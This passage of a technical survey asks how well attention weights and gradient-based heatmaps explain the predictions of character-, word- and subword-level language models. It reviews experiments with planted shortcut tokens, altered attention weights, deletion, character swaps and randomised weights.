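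The CNN also mislabelled some words, giving the correct Spanish gender for 84.62% of the test words. The comparison with the annotations used the score for the correct label in every annotated pair. It may have included mislabelled words, since the description contains no rule excluding them. For those words, there is little reason to expect the correct ending to have the highest score.

Changing the letters would help distinguish between these explanations. In "kronor", the LSTM's top pair was "k" and "r", with "o" and "r" second. If replacing the "k" lowered the score for the plural more than replacing the "o" did, the LSTM would depend on a letter of the stem; otherwise, the ranking would be wrong.

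### Letters that count against a label

The Spanish verb form "gusta" (likes) ends in "a" but has no gender. The CNN correctly gave it no gender, although a final "a" (the letter plus the end-of-word marker) was the most important two-character pattern in 34% of the words it correctly labelled feminine. Contextual decomposition gave the ending a positive score for "feminine" and the stem "gust" a larger negative score.

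A gradient norm, which has no sign, couldn't have shown that the stem and the ending pull in opposite directions.

Godin and colleagues then tested whether the same explanation held for other words. They collected all the words in the Spanish test set that end in "a" but aren't feminine. The CNN wrongly labelled 44 of them feminine, but not the other 199. In each word, they found the sets of letters with the most positive and the most negative score for "feminine". The positive scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups of words (p = 1.000), while the difference in negative scores was borderline (p = 0.070).

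They conclude that the CNN avoids the mistake when it finds enough negative evidence. The result is in that direction but misses the usual 0.05 threshold, so "gusta" is better evidence for what happened in one word than for a general rule. The explanation is also partly built into the comparison, because if two words have equally strong evidence for "feminine", the one with more evidence against it will tend to have the lower score for that label.

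### Negative affixes in subword models

In subword models, the decisive letters may not have a token of their own. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) studied negative affixes, such as "un-" in "unintended" and "-less" in "effortless", using a list of 2,089 negated words in which annotators had marked the affix.

T5's tokenizer did best, keeping the affix as a separate token in about 75% of the words. GPT-4's tokenizer did so in 67%. It splits "anticlinal" into "antic", "l" and "inal", so a token heatmap has no cell for "anti". Yet GPT-4 recognised 89.0% of the negated words as negated when the prompt included two examples, and it correctly classified 99.7% of the words without negation. Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between correct splitting and correct answers.

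Writing the words with a hyphen, as in "un-intended", made the tokenizers separate the affix more often. Accuracy on the negated words rose from 89.0% to 91.6% for GPT-4 and from 76.7% to 95.6% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The hyphen also marks where the prefix ends, so the improvement may not come from the change in tokenization alone.

A model that knows a negated word can also recognise it as negated without using its affix. When Truong and colleagues attached negative affixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly", GPT-4 recognised only 43.4% of them as negated. Many of the errors involved affixes that are ambiguous without a real word, such as "re-". Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model used the annotated affix.

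They also computed integrated gradients for Flan-T5-xxl, a subword model with 11 billion parameters. In selected examples, negative affixes had high scores when the model judged whether a word's sentiment was positive or negative. They saw no clear pattern when the model judged whether the word contained a negation, although the affix should matter most in that task. They don't report how often the highest score fell on the affix, so these heatmaps are only illustrations. The word list could support a proper test on a character-level model.

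### Gradient maps of hand-built networks

Testing Godin and colleagues' objection to gradients requires a network whose workings are fully known. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four LSTMs by hand instead of training them. The networks take single letters or brackets as input and solve their tasks perfectly.

The simplest network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Every letter counts equally, with opposite signs for a and b, and both gradient×input and integrated gradients showed this. The plain gradient gave every letter a score of zero, but only because Hao added up each letter's two derivatives, which are equal in size and opposite in sign. The gradient norm would have given all the letters the same positive score, which correctly reflects their equal importance but doesn't show which way each one counts.

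Two other networks detect certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" followed at any distance by a "b". One counts letters and pairs, while the other keeps only a summary of what it has processed so far. They always give the same answers, but their heatmaps were very different. For "aacb", gradient×input on the counting network gave both a's a score of zero, because either one is enough to complete the pair. On the other network, the plain gradient and gradient×input highlighted only the last letter, even though the answer also depends on an earlier one. In a deletion test, integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network but did little better than chance on the other.

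The fourth network predicts the next closing bracket, a task similar to those Karpathy and colleagues used to study memory. The correct answer depends on the last bracket still open. All three gradient methods gave every bracket a score of zero, but layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, found the matching bracket.

Hao attributes the blank maps to saturation. Blank maps are surprising for integrated gradients, because the scores should add up to the change in output from the baseline. The likely reason is numerical error, since a sum over evenly spaced points can entirely miss a very steep rise in output near the baseline.

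These results support Godin and colleagues' concern, but the networks are extreme cases. Hao chose very large weights to make the gates almost perfectly open. In the counting network for letter pairs, increasing one weight eventually made the gradient×input heatmap blank, while integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at much larger weights. A trained network may be far less saturated. Hao suggests contextual decomposition for future work but didn't test it, so the hand-built networks don't show whether it would have done better.

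### Planted words in trained classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison on trained models. They planted special tokens in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They then trained two classifiers, a word-level LSTM and the subword-level transformer BERT, on a mixture of the original and altered texts.

In the simplest case, a single token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second token was also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determined the label. Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned these rules. The models were at least 99.7% accurate on texts labeled by the planted rule, while models trained only on the original texts scored 50%, the same as guessing. This check makes the answer key much more reliable than a linguist's annotation.

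The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first for the single-token rule, or in the top two for the other rules. Each range covers all the datasets.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
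| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The gradient norm was the best method on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. Gradient×input found every planted token on the LSTM but did poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information bypass each layer, make its gradients less noisy. That might explain why the norm did well on BERT, but not why gradient×input did poorly.

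The results also depended on small implementation choices. Taking the mean of the derivatives instead of their norm reduced the share on BERT to between 0.38 and 0.45 with logits. Hao's sum of derivatives ranks letters in the same order as the mean, so the merging rule may partly explain the plain gradient's poor results in Hao's study. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients on BERT from zeros to the mask symbol raised the single-token results to between 0.69 and 0.99.

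These figures all come from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural signal, the names of actors in film reviews. They trained GPT-2, a subword model, with one actor appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

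The planted names occurred in just 0.3% of the training reviews, but putting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%. Eshuijs and colleagues compared this name's scores with those of random names in the same reviews. Integrated gradients separated the two less well than LIME or their own method, which combines attention weights with the evidence for a label that each attention head passes on. They didn't test the gradient norm, so it isn't clear whether its success on BERT extends to GPT-2.

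Bastings and colleagues' results on two-token rules are more relevant to character-level models than their single-token results, because a cue such as "-ing" or "un-" usually spans several letters. Most methods did worse on the two-token rules. The ranking of methods also changed with the architecture, so the gradient norm's success on BERT is weak evidence that it will work on a byte-level transformer, and weaker evidence that it will work on a character-level LSTM.

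There is no known study from 2025 or 2026 that plants a cue in the input of a trained character-level model and compares gradient maps on it, though one may exist. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022) computes a version of gradient×input for individual characters, using the absolute value of the gradient, and reports consistent scores over many inputs. But a method can be consistent and still highlight the wrong characters, as the plain gradient did when it marked only the last letter in one of Hao's networks.

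## Experiments that alter attention weights

Attention maps can be tested without a planted symbol. Researchers can change a trained model's attention weights, keep the text the same and check whether the prediction changes. If very different weights give the same prediction, there is reason to doubt that the original map explains it.

The best-known experiments date from 2019 and use classifiers that take whole words as input. In most of these classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM computes a hidden state for each word, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Such a model produces only one attention map per text, so researchers don't have to choose among layers and heads.

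### Agreement with gradients and deletion

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models with attention to classify film reviews, tweets, news and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, it would agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights would change the predictions.

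To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by the effect of deleting the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The ranges in the table cover the two classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no LSTM |
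|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings put a little over two thirds of the word pairs in the same order, compared with half expected by chance.

The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its correlations are higher partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. If a word affects only its own hidden state, its gradient then contains its attention weight as a factor. Deletion scores don't have this problem, and their correlation with attention was also much higher in the simpler model, by about 0.375 on average. The LSTM therefore seems to weaken the agreement.

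Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and ranking them arbitrarily could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the same noise affects gradients and deletion scores, which still usually agreed with each other better than either did with attention. They also say that gradients are not the ground truth. Gradient maps of Hao's hand-built LSTMs sometimes missed the decisive characters, so a low correlation between two maps does not show which one is wrong.

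### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing the hidden states, and recorded the median change in the output. For one film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the model's output was still 0.01. They measured the difference between maps with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose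 divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

The number of weights explains much of this. An average IMDB review in the study has 179 words and so 179 weights. Many combinations of these weights can add up to 1 and produce the same output. Even in the three-character example, where the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output of 0.5.

The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words give strong evidence of the disease, so the model's output drops if attention moves away from them.

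### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. Their models sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the final layer again.

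"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first tests single weights, in a model whose last attention layer covers sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted label for 9.2% of the Yahoo questions, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence, so the weights were informative. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label.

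Serrano and Smith next removed items one after another until the label changed. They tried four orders:

- from the highest attention weight to the lowest
- at random
- by the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight
- by that gradient multiplied by the weight

The attention order usually did better than the random order but worse than the gradient order. In every model with an encoder (an LSTM-like or convolutional network before the attention layer), the gradient order changed the label first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

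Many models kept their original label until most of the items were gone. This alone doesn't count against attention, because a document may contain ten sentences that each support the same label, and any ranking would have to remove all ten to change it. The comparison with gradients is stronger evidence, although it favours gradients in one respect, because they, unlike attention weights, are calculated for the predicted label. A sentence that supports the second most likely label can receive a large attention weight, and removing it strengthens the original decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a broader definition of importance would count such a sentence as important.

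The results also depended on how far the encoder spreads information. Labels changed soonest in models without an encoder, later in those with a convolutional encoder that covers only nearby words, and latest in those with a recurrent encoder that covers the whole text. In models without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Uniform, adversarial and transplanted weights

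Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the alternative weights in Jain and Wallace's search. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, and its other layers learn to work with those weights. Choosing new weights separately for each text breaks this connection. Madsen and colleagues' 2026 definition of faithfulness supports the objection because it counts only alterations that training prepared the model for, and training doesn't prepare a classifier for arbitrary attention weights.

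Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, performance hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other), so they excluded both datasets. If a model does just as well with uniform weights, finding that shuffling its attention weights makes no difference is little evidence about attention in general.

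Next, they trained an adversary, a complete second LSTM that should make the same predictions as the first but with different attention. Its training minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. A single set of learned parameters had to produce the weights for every text, which is much harder than finding new weights for one text at a time.

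The third experiment inserted attention weights into a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights highlight words that are informative by themselves, they should improve the network's performance. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
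|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial LSTM, λ = 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
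| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDB, the adversary matched the original LSTM's F1 score with very different attention weights (a divergence of 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69). But the simple network did worse with the adversary's weights, scoring 0.700, than with the original LSTM's, scoring 0.905. The adversary's weights lowered performance on every dataset except Anaemia, where they were also closest to the originals.

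The transplant shows that the original weights pick out words that help predict the label. It doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, because each word's hidden state also contains information from neighbouring words. The adversary could perform well with attention on an uninformative word because that word's hidden state held information about the rest of the review.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one, so finding another doesn't refute it. This is a good reply if an explanation only has to be plausible, but it is less convincing if the explanation has to be faithful. They accept that their adversarial results should make people cautious about treating an attention map as the only true explanation of a prediction.

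But the adversary is also limited evidence against the original attention map, because it is a different model. Two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, so both maps could be faithful even if they look nothing alike.

Later work suggests that the result depends on the task and on training. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the adversarial method failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and sentence-pair tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added training objectives that tie each hidden state more closely to its own word. With one of these objectives, replacing the learned weights with uniform ones lowered a newsgroup classifier's score by 76.3 points, compared with 9.8 points without it. On another news dataset, the drop was slightly smaller with the same objective (1.5 points)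 than without it (2.3 points).

### Why deeper layers attend to mixtures

Attention weights after a recurrent encoder or the first layer of a transformer apply to vectors that already combine several inputs. Suppose a two-layer character-level model with one head per layer has received "cat".

| Weights | c | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, at "c" | 1 | – | – |
| First layer, at "a" | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
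| First layer, at "t" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second layer, at "t" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Both layers combined, at "t" | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

In the second layer's map, "t" has the darkest cell, with a weight of 0.8, but the vector at "t" consists mostly of information from "c". Summing over every route back to "c" gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.71, and "t" contributes the least of the letters.

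Real transformers also add each position's previous vector to a layer's output, which would raise the share of "t". Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, traces weights back through all the layers in a similar way. Liu and colleagues note, however, that rollout still doesn't directly measure how much an input influences the output. It leaves out what the vectors contain and what the rest of the network does with them.

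Mixing of information between positions is probably a bigger problem for character-level models than for word-level ones, because character-level models have to combine letters before they can use a word. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, attention weights were least useful for ranking importance when encoders combined the most context. None of the 2019 experiments tested characters, so the claim about character-level models is an inference from word-level results.

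### Which inputs mattered and how information moves

Bastings and Filippova responded to the dispute by asking who needs the explanation and what for. They argue that in most of the papers, the intended user is a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered most to a prediction. Gradient, propagation and occlusion methods address that question directly. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass, which weakens the usual practical argument for attention, that it's easy to extract. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention maps by comparing them with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

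Bastings and Filippova's argument is sound for a developer with that question, although gradients aren't reliable either, as the experiments with planted words showed. They acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable and that a list of scores explains a prediction only in a narrow sense.

The best defence of attention is that it serves a different purpose, which is to show how information moves inside the model. A developer might want to know whether a particular head connects a closing bracket with its opening one. A gradient map can show that the opening bracket affects the output, but it can't identify the head because it adds up the effects of all the routes through the network. Bastings and Filippova cite studies that found distinct functions for some transformer heads.

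Changing one attention weight affects a single route from a character, so it is also more informative for this question than deleting the character, which blocks all its routes at once. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes a method that multiplies the weight between two positions in one head by a chosen factor. If reducing the weight from the closing bracket to the opening one makes the model's code predictions worse, the model depends on that connection.

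Even this test has side effects. If the researcher rescales the other weights so that they still add up to 1, every other position contributes more to the head's output. Without rescaling, the output has an unusual size that may never have occurred in training.

### Gradients of attention

A researcher can also combine the two approaches by taking the gradient with respect to attention itself. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, did this for ESIM, an LSTM-based model that compares two sentences. ESIM computes a match eᵢⱼ between word i of the first sentence and word j of the second, before softmax turns the matches into weights. The researchers coloured each pair of words by

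|∂S/∂eᵢⱼ|

where S is the score of the model's decision. A large value means that a small change in how strongly the two words match would change the decision score a lot.

ESIM compared "A kid is playing in the garden" with three other sentences. It correctly decided that "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" contradicts it, that "A kid is having fun in the garden" follows from it, and that adding "with her family" makes the answer uncertain. The three attention maps looked much alike, even though the decisions differed. The gradient maps highlighted "is playing" with "taking a nap" for the contradiction, and "kid" with "her family" for the uncertain case.

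Of a small and a large version of ESIM, only the large one answered correctly for both "John ordered a book from amazon" and "Mary ordered a book from amazon" when each was paired with "A man ordered a book". Both models had similar attention weights between the names and "man", but only the large one had high gradients there, a difference that the weights alone would not have revealed.

These are selected examples, and Ghaeini and colleagues report no totals and no test in which they changed a highlighted match. Their method also takes the absolute value, which hides whether a stronger match would raise or lower the score. The two words in a pair stand for hidden states that already contain information from other words.

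In the three-character example, the gradients with respect to the matches are −0.3, 0.45 and −0.15. Unlike the attention weights, they show that more attention to the first character would lower the output. The gradients always sum to zero because raising every match by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes a related method for current language models. The method multiplies a token's attention-based weight by its value vector and by the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention layer's output, so the score reflects what the token contributes as well as how much attention it receives. Huang and Chan tested it on Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It did well when they removed high-scoring words, but no method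 was consistently best when they kept mainly those words.

Huang and Chan also distinguish tests that let the model recompute its attention weights after the text changes from tests that keep the original weights fixed. The two kinds of test can give different results. In the three-character example, replacing the first character's embedding with zeros changes the output by 0.5 if the model recomputes its attention weights, but has no effect if they stay fixed.

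### What carries over to large language models

It is unclear whether a large language model would make the same prediction with very different attention weights. The 2019 classifiers had one or two attention layers and mostly chose among ten or fewer labels, while a language model has many layers and predicts a probability for every possible next unit. Serrano and Smith also warned that their label test wouldn't suit language models, where almost any alteration might change the top prediction.

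Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention in four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones. The larger Llama model got worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

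This fits the earlier finding that a token can receive more attention without having more influence on the output, but it is weak evidence. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. They define "degradation" as the fall in attention with distance, and they describe no separate measure of how well the models predict text in this experiment, so the effects are hard to interpret.

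In another test, the models had to pick the right name from four invented ones. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and the smaller Llama model 58.5%. Llama's attention had also fallen further by that distance, by 89.7% compared with 81.7% for OPT. The difference between the models is therefore what one would expect if attention were a guide to performance, though Dangal and Shakya present it as evidence against that.

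A test outside language modelling shows more clearly that faithfulness can vary with the task. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared a fake-speech detector's attention weights with the effects of removing parts of its input. The two were positively correlated in one setting (0.62, p = 0.03). In another, the correlation was −0.28 and not significant, and removing a source that consistently drew attention reduced the error. Both attention maps were numerically stable, so the mismatch could not be detected from stability alone.

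Attention weights can still help to predict which inputs matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, which learns from deletion experiments how to combine the weights of a language model's many heads. AT2 estimates the effect of removing parts of the text about as well as much slower methods do. This contradicts the strongest reading of the 2019 results, that attention carries no information about importance. It doesn't show that ordinary attention maps are reliable, because AT2 has to learn from deletions which heads are informative. The approach could suit character-level models, where deleting every letter in turn is slow, but it would first need to be trained and tested on letters.

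## Tests of gradient maps by deletion, substitution and altered models

Much of the evidence against attention maps comes from comparing them with gradients, so gradient maps should have to pass similar tests. Researchers have tested them by deleting the units that a map highlights, swapping single characters and altering the model. Only the character swaps were tried on a character-level model, and the other results are for words, subword tokens or images.

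### Deletion and its main flaw

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to its original prediction for a text x, and let T be the units with the highest scores, for example the top 20%. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without T)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(T alone)

A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because removing the units that mattered should lower the probability a lot, while keeping only those units should lower it very little. If the probability of "positive" is 0.9 for a whole review, 0.3 without the map's top words and 0.8 for those words alone, the map's comprehensiveness is 0.6 and its sufficiency is 0.1.

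Both measures depend on text unlike the training data. Suppose a map of "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" gives the highest scores to "thin" and "superb". The first test runs the model on "The plot is but the acting is" and the second on "thin superb". Part of any change in the model's output may be a reaction to the broken sentences, an objection Madsen and colleagues raised to arbitrary baselines. Comparing the result with that of a random deletion of the same size helps, but different deletions break a sentence in different ways. Deleting individual characters can also turn one word into another.

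Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* that deleting a word also changes what its neighbours contribute, since a model may rely on the whole phrase. They instead kept all the words and set the highest-scoring embedding dimensions to zero in a convolutional network that reads whole words. On positive Yelp reviews, accuracy after zeroing 100 dimensions was 96.3% when the dimensions were chosen at random, 97.9% when they were chosen by the plain gradient and 6.7% when they were chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation. On negative reviews, accuracy stayed above 96% with all three methods.

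The comparison that makes the gradient look useless here is unfair, because a plain gradient measures sensitivity, while setting a dimension to zero tests its contribution. Gradient×input would have been a better method to compare. Sarpong and Commey list a version of relevance propagation as equivalent to gradient×input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

### A comparison on three kinds of classifier

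Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained a CNN and an LSTM on words, and BERT on subword tokens, to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. To test faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of lost performance, which avoids choosing one arbitrary cut-off. Gradient methods did best on this test.

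They also measured four other properties:

- agreement with the words that people had marked as important
- how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- whether models with similar activations have similar maps
- whether texts with similar activations have similar maps

The table gives the average of all five measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Each range covers the three tasks.

| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
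|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.19–0.52 | 0.21–0.47 | 0.17–0.34 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.69–0.78 | 0.63–0.88 | 0.58–0.80 |
| Gradient×input, L2 norm | 0.68–0.80 | 0.64–0.88 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Gradient×input, mean | 0.31–0.43 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.43–0.48 |
| LIME | 0.55–0.81 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.23–0.76 |
| Occlusion | 0.32–0.56 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.59–0.68 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods perform best overall. But their average is a poor guide to faithfulness because it includes agreement with people, which measures plausibility. On film reviews with BERT, occlusion scored 0.32 and random scores got 0.52. It is implausible that random scores describe BERT better than occlusion, which directly measures the effect of removing a word.

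Whether scores were merged by their mean or their L2 norm made more difference than whether they came from the gradient or gradient×input. The mean must do worse because it keeps the signs. Positive and negative entries cancel, and a word that counts strongly against the label drops to the bottom of the ranking, while the L2 norm can put it at the top. Atanasova and colleagues suggest instead that the mean smooths out differences because it averages so many values, but dividing every score by the same number can't change a ranking.

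The result for BERT agrees with the planted-word experiments, in which the gradient norm found nearly every planted token and signed gradient×input did poorly. The two studies' results for LSTMs conflict, because signed gradient×input found every planted token in the planted-word experiments.

### Removing the least important words

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest gradient×input score, recomputing the scores each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. If the scores were a good guide, the important words should be left at the end.

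The words left after deletion were mostly nonsense. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly from a short paragraph, and it gave the same answer when the question was cut to "did", with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. Searching over several orders of removal left an average of 2.3 words for questions about a paragraph, 1.5 for the second sentence of a pair and 2.3 for questions about an image.

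People did much worse on most of these tasks with the reduced texts. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. Accuracy hardly changed for sentence pairs with an uncertain relation (55.4% to 52.7%). When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between a reduced text and one with randomly deleted words, the votes were split almost evenly.

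These results also show a weakness in the sufficiency measure. A map that highlighted only "did" would have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the score for highlighting the entire question, even though a reader couldn't tell from that word what the question was.

Feng and colleagues attribute wrong-looking gradient maps more to the models than to the maps. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest gradient importance of any word. Removing it makes it impossible to tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence stayed around 0.9, so the model hardly used the word. This is a good defence of gradients, because it shows that a map can be faithful to the model even when it looks implausible to people.

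It doesn't cover every case. In another question, removing one low-scoring word moved "advertisement" from the highest score to the lowest. Those scores came from deleting words one at a time, so the instability isn't limited to gradient maps. A heatmap describes the model's behaviour on one exact text, and even a small edit may change the ranking.

Feng and colleagues lessened the problem by training their models further to be uncertain about the reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same, while the average length of the reduced questions about paragraphs grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. All these experiments removed whole words. A character-level version would need a careful comparison with people, who can often read a sentence that is missing many letters.

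### Swapping one character for another

Substitution damages the text less than removing a fifth of it, and it tests the gradient's own prediction. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) describes gradient attribution as the linear part of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near one point. If character a at position i becomes character b, the linear estimate of the change in the output is

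S(with b) − S(with a) ≈ gᵢ·(e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. Replacing the character with a zero embedding gives −gᵢ·eᵢ, so gradient×input is a special case with the sign reversed.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) attacked a character-level classifier by using the gradient of the training loss to estimate which character swap would increase the loss most, then repeating the search. A few changes greatly lowered the classifier's accuracy, so the gradient contains useful information about single characters.

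An attacker only needs the estimates to rank the swaps well, though, while a heatmap also shows their sizes. The earlier three-character model has six possible swaps in which one character becomes a copy of another:

| Swap | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| First becomes second | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Third becomes second | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| First becomes third | −0.06 | 0.30 |
| Third becomes first | −0.17 | −0.10 |
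| Second becomes first | −0.29 | −0.58 |
| Second becomes third | −1.39 | −0.75 |

The estimates are in the correct order, so an attack guided by them would succeed at once. They would mislead anyone who took them as measurements, because one has the wrong sign and several are far off in size.

The estimate fails for three main reasons. First, a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, but swapping one character for another is a large step, since no real character lies between "a" and "b".

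Second, the output may be saturated at the starting point, so the estimate is close to zero even if the swap has a large effect. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proposes adding second derivatives for this reason.

Third, characters interact. In the three-character model, turning the first character into the third changes the output by 0.30, and turning the second into the first changes it by −0.58. These changes add up to −0.28, but making both substitutions together changes the output by −0.75. Feng and colleagues make the same point about word heatmaps, which suggest a weighted sum even when the model combines the words nonlinearly.

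Anyone can check how serious these errors are in a byte-level model by running every single-byte swap in a short sentence and comparing the actual changes with the estimates from one backward pass. The more closely they agree, the more that model's gradients can be trusted for single-byte changes in that sentence.

### Random weights

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network learned in training, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned.

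Plain gradient maps changed when the model's layers were randomized, so they passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced similar maps even when the upper layers were random. Maps that multiply the gradient by the input also kept traces of the input image, because the image was one of the factors.

A text map can have a similar problem. If the embedding of "z" is three times as long as that of "e", the L2 norm of gradient×input will tend to highlight every "z", whatever the later layers compute. This score was among the best in Atanasova and colleagues' comparison, so a user should check the lengths of the embeddings before drawing conclusions from such a map.

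Atanasova and colleagues ran a related test on words and subword tokens. They took five trained copies of each model and five with random weights, and checked whether pairs of copies with more similar activations also had more similar maps. Gradient methods did well, but no method was best in every case, and occlusion scored highest for the LSTM. This test is less strict than Adebayo and colleagues' because it only requires a correlation.

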